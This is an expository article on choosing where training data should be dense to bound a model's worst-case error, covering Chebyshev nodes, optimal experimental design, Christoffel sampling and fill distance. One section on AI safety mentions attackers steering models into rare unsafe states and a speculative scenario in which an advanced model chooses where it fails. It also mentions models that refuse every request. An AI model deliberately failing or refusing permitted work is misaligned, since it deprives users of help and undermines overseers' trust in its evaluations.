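# Choosing where training data should be dense to control a model's worst-case error

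## What worst-case error is and why average error does not bound it

The worst-case error of a machine-learning model, or its uniform error, is the largest error the model makes on any input in a stated domain. Most training and testing instead focus on the average error, which is the expected error on a random input. A model can have a tiny average error and a large worst-case error. People who build datasets have some influence over the worst-case error because they decide where in the input space the examples lie and how much each one counts.

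A model learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input (a photograph, a sentence, a point on a line) with a label, the desired output for that input. A loss function measures the gap between the model's output and the label, and training adjusts the model to make the loss small over the examples. The input distribution, P, assigns a probability to each region of the input space. In a hospital archive, for example, X-rays of adults may be common and X-rays of infants rare. Examples collected without selection follow P, but a builder can depart from P by choosing how many examples to collect from each region. Sampling density is the number of training examples in each region relative to the others.

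Write f for the true function, f̂ for the model and X for the domain. Then

$$\text{average error} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,|f(x)-\hat f(x)|, \qquad \text{uniform error} = \sup_{x\in X}|f(x)-\hat f(x)|,$$

where "sup" is, for practical purposes, the maximum. The average depends on P. The maximum depends only on the domain, so a bound on it holds for whatever distribution of inputs the model meets later.

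Suppose the error is 1 on a region of probability one in a million and 0 everywhere else. The average error is then 0.000001. If the error in that region were 1,000, the average would still be only 0.001. A small average does limit how often large errors occur, since the probability of an error of at least t is at most the average error divided by t, but it does not limit how large they can be. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal the problem. A test set of 10,000 inputs from P misses the bad region about 99% of the time, and the model then gets a perfect score.

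A real network's largest error can also be far above its average error. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as big, even though the function has only one input and the sample points were drawn uniformly. In another experiment, with 100 samples and a second network as the target, the largest error was about ten times the average and came from narrow spikes in the target that fell between sample points. Berner and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing accuracy on every input can require infeasibly many examples. They name some uses where average accuracy is not enough, which are solving differential equations numerically, checking identity by face, and any application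 whose inputs differ in distribution from the training data.

### Inputs, groups, target functions and random outputs

So far, "worst" has meant the maximum error over inputs. Researchers also use the word for the maximum over groups of inputs, over the functions that could have produced the data, or over the random outputs a model gives for one input. A guarantee on one of these maximums does not necessarily imply a guarantee on another.

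A group is a set of inputs with something in common, such as photographs of waterbirds against a land background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define worst-group error as the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\hat f;(x,y))],$$

where P_g is the distribution within group g and ℓ is the loss. If the groups together make up P, and one measures all three quantities with the same loss, worst-group error lies between average error and uniform error. It can still hide a bad region inside a group.

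Sagawa and colleagues trained networks the usual way, by minimising average loss, on three datasets where a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, hair colour correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, words like "never" correlate with contradiction.

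| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On CelebA, a model that was right almost 95% of the time was wrong on more than half of one group. Training accuracy did not reveal this failure, because it was at least 99.9% even on the worst group. Average accuracy does not reveal it either, because large groups dominate the average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) makes the same point about average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data.

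Uniform error raises a further difficulty. It refers to the true function everywhere, while the builder knows that function only at the training points. Many functions agree there and differ elsewhere, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. Binev, Bonito and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Learning*, set this up as follows. Assume that f belongs to a function class K, a set of functions that expresses what one knows about the problem in advance. Keep only the members of K that fit the data, and call that set K_w. Then look for the single f̂ whose greatest distance from any member of K_w is smallest:

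$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f\in K_w}\|f-\hat f\|.$$

No method can guarantee an error smaller than this. Without assumptions about f, no method can guarantee any bound, because for any f̂ there are functions that fit the data but lie arbitrarily far from f̂.

Worst-case error depends on both what we assume about the function and where we place the data. Suppose we know that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0. With no assumption about f, f(½) could be a million. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 2, meaning that its output changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, then f(½) lies between −1 and 1, and guessing zero everywhere has a worst-case error of 1. Adding a third example with label 0 reduces that error to 0.5 if the example is at ½, but only to 0.9 if it is at 0.1.

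Foucart (2023), in *S-Procedure Relaxation*, distinguishes the local worst case, given the observed data, from the global worst case, over all data that could have been observed. Anyone who chooses all the training points before seeing any labels has to plan for the global worst case.

Language models can also fail at random, because they sample their answers and may answer the same prompt differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats inputs and outputs as separate axes of safety evaluation. On the output axis, if a model gets a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it produces about one harmful output a day.

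### Bounding a high quantile instead

A builder can often accept a model whose error is small on all but a stated fraction of inputs. The builder then needs a bound on a quantile of the error. The β-quantile, called value-at-risk in finance, is the smallest value such that at least a share β of the errors are at or below it. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) argue that a bound on the expected loss is not enough in many risk-sensitive applications, and they derive bounds on quantiles from the ranked losses in a sample instead of from the mean alone.

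A quantile ignores how bad things get beyond it. A related measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), averages over the worst share 1 − β. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp,$$

where F⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the loss. At β = 0 this is the average error, and as β approaches 1 it approaches the largest error on inputs that P can produce. In the one-in-a-million example the 99.9% quantile is exactly 0, so a bound on it misses the failure altogether. The average over the worst thousandth is 0.000001 / 0.001 = 0.001, which at least registers it. The fraction has to be smaller than the probability of the failure one cares about, and that probability is often what nobody knows.

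Minimising error in the tail also requires more data. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) constructs problems in which minimising the average error over the worst fraction of cases is exactly equivalent to ordinary learning where only that fraction of the examples carries any information. For the worst thousandth, 100,000 examples from P are then only as useful as about 100. A builder who knows where the tail lies can avoid much of this loss by sampling more densely there.

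Pushing worst-case error as low as possible can also leave a model with no practical use. Shi and colleagues describe a model that marks tumour pixels in medical images, where the risk is the share of tumour pixels it misses. Marking every pixel brings the risk to zero but makes the output useless. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request is safe but doesn't help anyone. Results from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over long tasks, also show that how often an agent refuses is not enough to rank its safety, and that fewer unsafe completions do not necessarily mean a better balance of safety and usefulness.

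### Worst-case aims in AI safety, and when the average will do

Safety fine-tuning further trains a language model on examples of safe conduct, including refusals of harmful requests, but the examples cover only a small fraction of what people may type. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues in its research agenda *Learning Theory* (2025) that safety arguments from average-case behaviour "do not provide high assurance" if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. As the arithmetic above shows, a region of probability one in a million matters little while inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who has found the region sends every input there. UK AISI adds that a single error could do substantial harm in fields such as medicine and law.

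Worst-case error matters even without attackers. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton argues for studying tiny failure probabilities because they can rise a great deal when the input distribution shifts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar case against training for average performance alone, and adds that the input space may be too large for a search to find every catastrophic input. UK AISI's alignment team makes a more speculative argument. Learning theory typically guarantees success in all but a small fraction ε of cases and treats the failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where it fails.

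The reasons for assuming the worst differ in what they require, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) argues that people conflate them. When something optimises against a developer, the rarity of a failure offers no protection, and closing only some of the gaps achieves little. When a process with no hostile aim picks from mostly bad options, the chance of a bad pick depends on the share of options that are bad, so it would be one half if half the options were good. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every message because a scheme that survives that assumption also works in milder conditions. Other people concentrate on bad scenarios because they expect their effort to make the most difference there, or because a hundred unlikely failures together deserve attention.

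The most important question for someone building a dataset is whether attackers will search for the model's weak points or ordinary users will occasionally hit them by chance. The quantity to control against attackers is the maximum error over everything they can type. For ordinary users, the probability of hitting a weak point also matters, and a tail average may be the better target.

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) argues that average behaviour is the right aim when no small set of decisions matters much and developers can collect new data and retrain before the damage adds up. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions made before the model can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano aims to keep the model's total shortfall, compared with a model that behaves as intended, to order ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision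 is then of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. The bound is informative only if ρk, the harm possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. There are standard proofs of such bounds for convex losses, but for neural networks Christiano gives a heuristic argument.

Where the conditions hold, as they plausibly do for a film recommender, the builder can train on the inputs the system receives and need not anticipate difficult ones. These conditions do not make a system harmless, because, as Christiano points out, a situation could still deteriorate through many small steps that people fail to understand.

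Worst-case training can also lower average performance. Sagawa and colleagues warn that protecting against too broad a family of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to situations that will not occur. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) addresses the same problem by requiring robustness to most small changes of an input instead of all of them. Even the lowest achievable worst-case error may be too high to accept, and the builder will then have given up average accuracy without getting a useful guarantee.

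### What a dataset builder has to settle

Binev and colleagues distinguish data fixed by someone else, data drawn at random, and measurements the builder can choose. When the builder can choose, the method depends first on what they know about the function. For instance, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree below m. Physics provides comparable knowledge for many differential equations, but Binev and colleagues call the appropriate class of functions for images "open for debate", and the situation for language is probably no better.

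A builder who cannot describe the function may still believe that similar inputs call for similar outputs. Using that belief requires a meaningful distance between inputs. For text and images, this is usually the distance between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the inputs. Using this distance also assumes that inputs with nearby embeddings have similar right answers. That assumption is risky for safety data, where a dangerous request and an innocent one may differ by a single word.

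The choice of points also depends on whether the builder can collect labels in rounds. If so, the first model's errors or uncertainty can guide the next round (active learning). Otherwise, the builder must choose all the points in advance, so they have to work well for every function the builder still considers possible.

The builder may or may not know which group each training example belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues assume a group label on every training example, but not on the inputs the model receives later. With these labels, the builder can count the examples in each group, measure the model's error on each group, and collect more data where the error is high. Without them, the builder has to use distances or the model's mistakes to find the region where it fails.

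## Placing training points when the form of the function is known

The best sampling density depends on the function class, even for the same domain and number of examples. Evenly spaced points are optimal if the builder knows only how fast the function can change, but fitting a high-degree polynomial requires far more data near the ends of the interval than in the middle. Approximation theory and statistics provide exact results for such cases, and also show how much a wrong assumption increases the error.

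### Functions with a known Lipschitz constant

Take the functions on a circle of circumference 1 whose Lipschitz constant is 1, with distances measured along the circle. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, use this class as their introductory example. Suppose the builder has exact labels y₁, …, yₙ at the points x₁, …, xₙ. Each label limits the function everywhere else, because at x the function can be at most yᵢ plus the distance to xᵢ, and at least yᵢ minus that distance. Together the labels give an upper and a lower envelope:

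$$h^+(x)=\min_i\,\big(y_i+\text{dist}(x,x_i)\big),\qquad h^-(x)=\max_i\,\big(y_i-\text{dist}(x,x_i)\big).$$

Every function in the class that fits the data lies between the envelopes, and the envelopes also belong to the class. The best prediction at x is therefore halfway between them, and the largest possible error there is half the gap. If xᵢ is the nearest example to x, half the gap is at most dist(x, xᵢ). The worst-case error is therefore at most the fill distance, the greatest distance from any input to its nearest example.

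No method can do better with the same points. Let f₀(x) be the distance from x to the nearest example. Both f₀ and −f₀ have Lipschitz constant 1 and are zero at every example. The builder sees n zeros in either case, so any prediction at x is wrong by at least f₀(x) for one of the two functions. Krieg and Ullrich call f₀ a fooling function. In the experiment by Berner and colleagues, narrow spikes between sample points had the same effect on a real network.

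Spacing the points evenly makes the fill distance as small as possible. The arcs that reach a distance r to either side of each of the n examples have a total length of at most 2nr. If r is less than 1/(2n), they cannot cover the circle, so some input is at least r away from every example. No placement can therefore have a fill distance below 1/(2n), which even spacing achieves. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the worst-case error with even spacing is L/(2n). Waiting for some labels before choosing the later points does not improve this guarantee, because the labels may all turn out to be zero.

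Concentrating training points in one region reduces accuracy elsewhere. Twelve evenly spaced points have a worst-case error of 1/24, or about 0.042. With eight points on one half of the circle and four on the other, the largest gap between neighbours is 1/8 and the error rises to 1/16, or about 0.063. Uneven density helps if the function can change faster in one region. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 2 on one half and 1 on the other. Even spacing then gives an error of 0.083 on the steeper half, whereas eight points there and four on the other half give 0.063 on both. In one dimension, the density should be proportional to the local Lipschitz constant.

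Random sampling gives a much larger uniform error than even spacing because the largest gap between training points sets the bound. With 1,000 random points on the circle, the largest gap averages about 7.5 thousandths of the circumference, compared with one thousandth for even spacing, so the worst-case error is about 7.5 times as large. The average distance from an input to its nearest example only doubles. Krieg and Ullrich explain that a few large gaps do little harm to the average error if the typical gap is of order 1/n.

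The midpoint of the envelopes is easy to compute here. Any other model that fits every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 also lies between the envelopes, so its error is guaranteed to be at most twice the optimum, or 1/n for evenly spaced points. In practice, it is hard to bound the Lipschitz constants of both the model and the true function.

Smoother functions need fewer examples. If the first s derivatives are bounded, evenly spaced points are still optimal up to a constant factor, and the uniform error falls in proportion to n⁻ˢ, where n is the number of points. Doubling the number of points divides the error by about 2 when s = 1 and by about 8 when s = 3.

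### Polynomial interpolation

Even spacing can fail badly when the model is a single polynomial of high degree. Let p be the polynomial of degree below n that fits the labels at n points, or nodes, on the interval [−1, 1]. If f has n derivatives, the error at x is

$$f(x)-p(x)=\frac{f^{(n)}(\xi)}{n!}\,w(x),\qquad w(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(x-x_i),$$

for some ξ in the interval. The builder has no control over the derivative f⁽ⁿ⁾, but the node polynomial w depends only on where the nodes are. For evenly spaced nodes, w is much larger near the ends of the interval than in the middle. With 11 nodes, its peak in the outermost gaps is about 87 times its peak next to the centre.

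Carl Runge found in 1901 that evenly spaced nodes can ruin the fit, a problem now called Runge's phenomenon. His example was the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. As the number of evenly spaced nodes grows, the interpolating polynomial oscillates more and more widely near the ends of the interval, and the largest error grows without limit.

The remedy is to put more nodes near the ends. The Chebyshev nodes are

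$$x_i=\cos\!\left(\frac{2i-1}{2n}\pi\right),\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

They are the horizontal positions of points spaced evenly around a semicircle. With 11 of them, the two outermost nodes on each side are 0.08 apart, while the nodes next to the centre are 0.28 apart. For large n, about 29% of the nodes lie in the outer tenth of the interval, where |x| exceeds 0.9. No other set of n nodes gives a smaller maximum of |w|, which is 2¹⁻ⁿ. Roberts, in *Choosing the Collocation Points*, gives the resulting bound on the uniform error:

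$$\max_x|f(x)-p(x)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}\,n!}\,\max_t|f^{(n)}(t)|.$$

For Runge's function this bound is useless, because the derivatives grow too fast. With 11 nodes it comes to more than 40,000. An exact formula gives the true errors instead. The polynomial (1 + 25x²)p(x) − 1 is zero at every node, so it equals w(x) times a linear factor, and evaluating it where 1 + 25x² = 0, at the imaginary numbers ±i/5, determines that factor. For an odd number of nodes placed symmetrically about zero, the result is

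$$|f(x)-p(x)|=\frac{5\,|x|\,|w(x)|}{|w(i/5)|\,(1+25x^2)}.$$

With 11 evenly spaced nodes, |w(i/5)| is about 0.00091, and the error peaks at about 1.9 near x = ±0.94, although the function never exceeds 1. With 11 Chebyshev nodes, |w(i/5)| is about 0.0043, and the largest error is about 0.11, near x = ±0.16. The Chebyshev nodes reduce the error near the ends but increase it between −0.2 and 0.2, where evenly spaced nodes keep it below 0.05.

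| Nodes | Placement | Lebesgue constant | Largest error on Runge's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Even | 30 | 1.9 |
| 11 | Chebyshev | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 21 | Even | 11,000 | 60 |
| 21 | Chebyshev | 2.9 | 0.015 |

The Lebesgue constant in the table, written Λ, compares interpolation with the best that any polynomial of the same degree could do. Let ℓᵢ be the polynomial that is 1 at node i and 0 at the other nodes. Then

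$$\Lambda=\max_x\sum_i|\ell_i(x)|,\qquad \max_x|f(x)-p(x)|\le(1+\Lambda)\,\max_x|f(x)-p^*(x)|,$$

where p* is the polynomial of degree below n with the smallest uniform error. This is a guarantee on the uniform error, and it does not involve derivatives. With 11 Chebyshev nodes, interpolation is at most 3.5 times worse than p*. The constant grows only logarithmically for Chebyshev nodes but exponentially for evenly spaced ones.

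Λ also bounds the effect of label errors. If each label is off by at most ε, the fitted curve moves by at most Λε, and some pattern of errors moves it that far. With 21 evenly spaced nodes, label errors of 0.001 can therefore shift the prediction by 11 somewhere in the interval, compared with at most 0.003 with Chebyshev nodes.

The density of training points and the model have to suit each other. Evenly spaced points are nearly optimal for smooth functions if the builder uses a suitable model, so even spacing alone does not cause Runge's phenomenon. Roberts suggests dividing the interval into pieces and joining low-degree polynomials, which requires control of only a few derivatives. Chebyshev nodes do not work for every function. Roberts notes that for any choice of nodes, there is a continuous function on which interpolation fails.

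### Noisy labels and optimal design

With noisy labels, a builder usually fits fewer coefficients than there are examples, and repeating an input becomes useful because the noise averages out. Statisticians call the choice of inputs in this setting optimal experimental design. Suppose that

$$y_i=\varphi(x_i)^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i,$$

where φ(x) is a known vector of d features, θ holds the unknown coefficients, and the noise terms εᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². For a quadratic, φ(x) = (1, x, x²) and d = 3. A design ξ states what share of the n examples goes to each input. After an ordinary least-squares fit, the variance of the prediction at x is

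$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\varphi(x)^\top M(\xi)^{-1}\varphi(x),\qquad M(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top\big].$$

The labels do not appear in this formula, so the builder can choose the whole design before collecting any.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design ξ maximises the determinant of M(ξ) ("D-optimal") exactly when it minimises the largest value of φ(x)ᵀM(ξ)⁻¹φ(x) over the domain ("G-optimal"). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states their equivalence theorem with a third equivalent condition, that this largest value is exactly d. No design can make the largest value smaller than d, because the average of φ(x)ᵀM(ξ)⁻¹φ(x) over the design's own points is always d. The smallest achievable maximum variance is therefore dσ²/n.

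The theorem makes it easy to check whether a design is optimal. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that one can compute the variance at each x and see whether it exceeds dσ²/n anywhere, without comparing the design with every other design. According to *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026), the variance is highest at the inputs where an optimal design places data, and the standard algorithms for finding optimal designs rely on the theorem.

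For a quadratic on [−1, 1], put a third of the data at each of −1, 0 and 1. The mean label at each of these inputs has variance 3σ²/n, and the fitted quadratic passes through the three means. Adding up their contributions at x gives

$$\text{Var}\,\hat f(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(3-4.5\,x^2(1-x^2)\right).$$

The variance is largest at −1, 0 and 1, where it equals 3σ²/n, so by the theorem no design has a lower maximum. Spreading the data uniformly over the interval instead gives a variance of 2.25σ²/n in the middle but 9σ²/n at the ends, so it would need three times as much data to match the maximum of the three-point design. When the function really is quadratic, the three-point design also has a lower average variance over the interval, 2.4σ²/n compared with 3σ²/n.

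Uniform spacing gets worse relative to the optimal design as the degree of the polynomial grows. For degree k, uniform spacing gives a variance of (k + 1)²σ²/n at the ends of the interval, while the optimal design has a maximum variance of (k + 1)σ²/n. Points placed with the Chebyshev density have a maximum variance of (2k + 1)σ²/n, which is less than twice the optimum.

The theorem bounds the variance at each input separately. The largest squared error of a single fit over the domain has a higher expected value than the maximum variance, because the worst input can differ from one noisy dataset to another. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that expected value is at most d times the maximum variance. For the three-point design, this bound is 9σ²/n if the true function is quadratic.

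*Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (2019) covers prediction at a point outside the region where the builder can collect data. It relates the lowest achievable variance at that point to the polynomial that is largest there in absolute value while staying between −1 and 1 on the region. For quadratics on [−1, 1], that polynomial is 2x² − 1. It equals 7 at x = 2, so the best design for predicting at x = 2 has a variance of 49σ²/n. This design puts one seventh of the data at −1 and three sevenths at each of 0 and 1. Even with the correct function class, predicting half an interval's length beyond the data needs about 16 times as many examples as predicting within it to reach the same variance.

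### The Christoffel function as a general recipe

Optimal designs can be hard to compute for complicated function classes. A random method that needs only a basis for the class comes close to the same efficiency. Let the class V consist of all combinations of d basis functions, and let P be the distribution over which the builder measures average error. Adcock (2024), in *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation*, reviews sampling methods based on

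$$K(x)=\max_{p\in V,\;p\neq 0}\frac{|p(x)|^2}{\mathbb{E}_P[p^2]}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\phi_j(x)|^2,$$

where φ₁, …, φ_d is a basis of V that is orthonormal under P, meaning that E_P[φᵢφⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call K the reciprocal Christoffel function, often shortened to Christoffel function, and its counterpart for a finite pool of inputs is the leverage score. K(x) is large where a function in the class can be large at x while being small on average. These are the inputs where a small average error gives the least reassurance.

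K also determines the variance of the prediction, which is Kσ²/n when the data follow P. *Approximate Optimal Designs for Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (2017) makes this link between the Christoffel function and optimal design. For quadratics under a uniform P, K is 9 at the ends of the interval and 2.25 at the centre.

In Christoffel sampling, the builder draws inputs with a density proportional to K(x) relative to P and multiplies each squared error in the fit by d/K(x). For quadratics, the data are four times as dense at the ends as at the centre. The weights compensate for the uneven density, so with enough data the fit approaches the function in V with the smallest mean squared error under P.

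Write v(x) for the sampling density relative to P. With probability at least 1 − ε, the fit is accurate and stable if the number of examples satisfies

$$n\;\ge\;C\cdot\max_x\frac{K(x)}{v(x)}\cdot\log\frac{2d}{\epsilon}.$$

The average of K under P is always d, so the maximum in this condition is at least d. Sampling from the Christoffel density makes it exactly d. Sampling from P makes it equal to the maximum of K, which is d² for polynomials on an interval with uniform P. For polynomials of degree 10 (d = 11), 99% confidence and the constant in Adcock's theorem for a distortion of one half (C ≈ 9.2), about 780 Christoffel samples or about 8,600 uniform samples meet the condition. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer samples may also work.

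A single draw of the points then works for every target function at once. However, the guarantee only limits the error averaged over inputs: the root-mean-square error under P is at most a constant times the uniform error of the best function in V. A bound on the uniform error follows because the difference between the fitted function and the best one also belongs to V, so its largest absolute value is at most √(max K) times its root mean square. For the degree-10 polynomials that factor is 11. A builder who cares about the uniform error has to accept this weaker bound or use more data.

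### Extending the recipe towards neural networks

The networks of a given architecture do not form a class of this kind, because the sum of two such networks is generally not a network of the same size. *CAS4DL* (Adcock, Cardenas and Dexter, 2022) avoids this problem by treating the network's second-to-last layer as a basis. Each unit in that layer is a function of the input, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these functions. The method computes an orthonormal basis for the functions on a fine grid of candidate inputs, draws new examples according to the Christoffel function, retrains the network from its current weights, and repeats.

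They compared this with uniform random sampling on four smooth test functions with between 1 and 16 inputs, using 1,000 to 5,000 examples. Networks with smooth activation functions (tanh and ELU) benefited most, and on one of the test functions their errors were often two to ten times smaller for the same amount of data. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, improved when the function had one or two inputs. With 8 or 16 inputs, they did about as well as under uniform sampling, and in one case slightly worse. On one function with 16 inputs, no network improved. All these results are for relative root-mean-square error, so they do not show whether the largest error fell.

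The theory for a fixed class does not directly apply either. Each round of training changes the functions in the second-to-last layer, so the earlier examples suit a basis the network no longer has. Adcock and colleagues expect those examples to remain good, though not necessarily optimal.

The later paper *CS4ML* (Adcock, Cardenas and Dexter, 2023) proves a guarantee for some nonlinear classes, including when the data are not function values but, for example, gradients or frequency measurements from a scanner. If every difference between two functions in the class lies in one of s linear spaces of dimension at most d, on the order of sd·log(sd) examples are enough. The guarantee covers the expected squared error in the problem's Hilbert-space norm, which is an average over the domain, sometimes with derivatives included. The factor s is a serious limitation because it can be very large for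 classes such as sparse functions, although a more specific analysis can reduce it there.

The theorem fully covers only one of the three experiments, the one on polynomials. Its target was a smooth function of 2, 4 or 8 inputs, and each example gave both the function's value and its gradient. Christoffel sampling worked well, but with ordinary random sampling the error did not fall, and sometimes grew, as the numbers of examples and coefficients rose together. In a simulated MRI scan, the researchers used a generative model of brain images to choose which frequencies to measure, and got clearly better reconstructions from less than 1% of the full data. They also trained a network to solve Burgers' equation, whose solution develops a steep front. The sampling method concentrated examples near the front without being given its location in advance.

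*CS4ML* compares its method only with ordinary random sampling. Adcock and colleagues say that specialised methods are known to beat that baseline in the MRI and differential-equation problems, and that their own method improved on it only marginally in some other cases. The results support using the model's current features to guide sampling in scientific computing. They provide little evidence about language models, where nobody can draw an arbitrary input and compute its right answer from an equation.

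### When the assumed class is wrong

A design that is optimal for one class of functions can miss features of functions outside it. Suppose the true function is zero except for a triangular bump of height 1 between x = 0.02 and x = 0.26. The 11 Chebyshev nodes include 0 and 0.28 with none in between, so every label is zero, the fitted polynomial is zero, and the largest error is 1. The 11 evenly spaced nodes include 0.2, where the label is nonzero, so they would at least show that the function is not zero everywhere.

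Adding Chebyshev nodes would eventually reveal the bump, but the three-point design puts every example at −1, 0 or 1, so it can't reveal a bump between those inputs however many examples the builder collects. A quadratic also passes exactly through any three mean labels, so the builder can't detect the bump from the quality of the fit. The design is efficient because it uses no examples to test whether the function is quadratic.

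A builder who is unsure which assumption holds risks less with Chebyshev nodes, which are moderately denser near the ends, than with even spacing and a high-degree polynomial. If the function turns out to have only a bounded Lipschitz constant L, and the builder switches to a suitable model, the worst-case error with 11 Chebyshev nodes is 0.14L, compared with 0.10L for evenly spaced ones. The ratio approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as n grows. Fitting a high-degree polynomial to evenly spaced data can inflate the error exponentially.

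Meng, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *LowCon*, study this problem for linear regression on a subset of a larger pool. They suppose that the true function is linear plus an unknown term h, with |h(x)| at most α times the length of x. If X is the matrix of selected inputs, the expected squared error of the fitted coefficients is at most

$$\sigma^2\,\text{tr}\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{tr}(X^\top X)}{\lambda_{\min}(X^\top X)},$$

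where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The first term comes from noise and shrinks as the builder adds data. The second comes from the wrong model, and adding more data in the same proportions leaves it unchanged. It is smallest when the selected inputs vary equally in all directions. The *LowCon* method therefore generates evenly spread target points and picks the nearest available input to each. Its bound is a worst case over h and concerns the coefficients, so it does not directly limit the largest prediction error.

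In simulations, Meng and colleagues selected between 20 and 200 examples from pools of 10,000. Picking the most extreme inputs and sampling by leverage without weights both worked well when the linear model was correct, but became unreliable when it was wrong, and were sometimes worse than random choice. *LowCon* consistently beat random choice, and leverage sampling with weights did so in most cases. The result for weighted sampling fits the theory above, since with weights the fit still estimates the best approximation under P even when no function in the class is correct.

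The same risk arises with generative models. DeLise and Dexter (2026), in *Active Learning for Conditional Generative Compressed Sensing*, reconstruct images from a few frequency measurements, using the image generator Stable Diffusion as the function class. One text prompt determines which frequencies to measure, and another determines which images count as candidates. The number of measurements their theorem requires grows with the largest ratio, across frequencies, of K for the candidate class to the probability of sampling that frequency. This ratio can become very large if sampling based on the first prompt neglects a frequency that matters for the second. In their estimates, it was lowest when the prompts matched.

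Matching the design to the class did not always give the best image, though. For an image generated from the prompt "sunset beach", measurements chosen for that prompt gave a perceptual error of 0.403, where lower is better. A generic rule favouring low frequencies gave 0.343 with the same reconstruction prompt. The tailored design fitted the measurements more closely, and DeLise and Dexter note that their theorem bounds squared error, not perceived quality. Both designs had much lower perceptual error than uniform sampling, which averaged 0.857 across the reconstruction prompts.

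Their experiments also guard against assuming the wrong class by having half the sampling probability follow the Christoffel function and making the other half uniform. The ratio K/v is then at most twice its value under pure Christoffel sampling if the assumed class is right, and at most twice its value under uniform sampling whatever the true class is. DeLise and Dexter chose the half-and-half split arbitrarily, and a builder more confident in the assumed class could make the uniform share smaller.

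## Covering a pool of examples when only distances are known

A builder may not know what form the function takes but still have a large pool of unlabelled inputs, a budget for labelling some of them, and a way to measure the distance between any two. If nearby inputs have similar right answers, the builder can limit the worst-case error by choosing which inputs to label so that every input is close to a labelled one. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, call this passive sampling because it uses only the inputs' positions, not labels or model predictions. The same selection can therefore be used for several models and prediction tasks.

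### Fill distance and farthest point sampling

Write D for the pool and L for the inputs the builder selects for labelling. The fill distance is

$$h=\max_{x\in D}\ \min_{x_j\in L}\ \|x-x_j\|,$$

the distance from the worst-covered input to its nearest selected one. The separation distance is half the smallest distance between two selected inputs, so it is close to zero if the selection contains near-duplicates.

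A small h does not guarantee that inputs outside the pool are close to a labelled example. If an input in the domain is at least η from everything in the pool, it is also at least η from every labelled example, whichever ones the builder selects, and only collecting more inputs can bring that distance below η.

The k-center problem is to find the selection of a given size with the smallest fill distance. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves it exactly for every large pool. Farthest point sampling is a simple approximation that starts from an arbitrary input and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything selected so far.

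Suppose a pool has eight inputs on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12, and the method starts at 3. It next adds 12, the farthest input, at a distance of 9. Now 0 and 6 are tied for farthest, each at a distance of 3 from its nearest selected input, so the method may take either. If it takes 0, the fourth pick is 6, which leaves every input within 1 of a selected one.

| Number selected | Input added | Fill distance | Smallest possible fill distance |
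|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

With three examples, the selection 1, 4 and 12 would have been better, but farthest point sampling never undoes an earlier choice.

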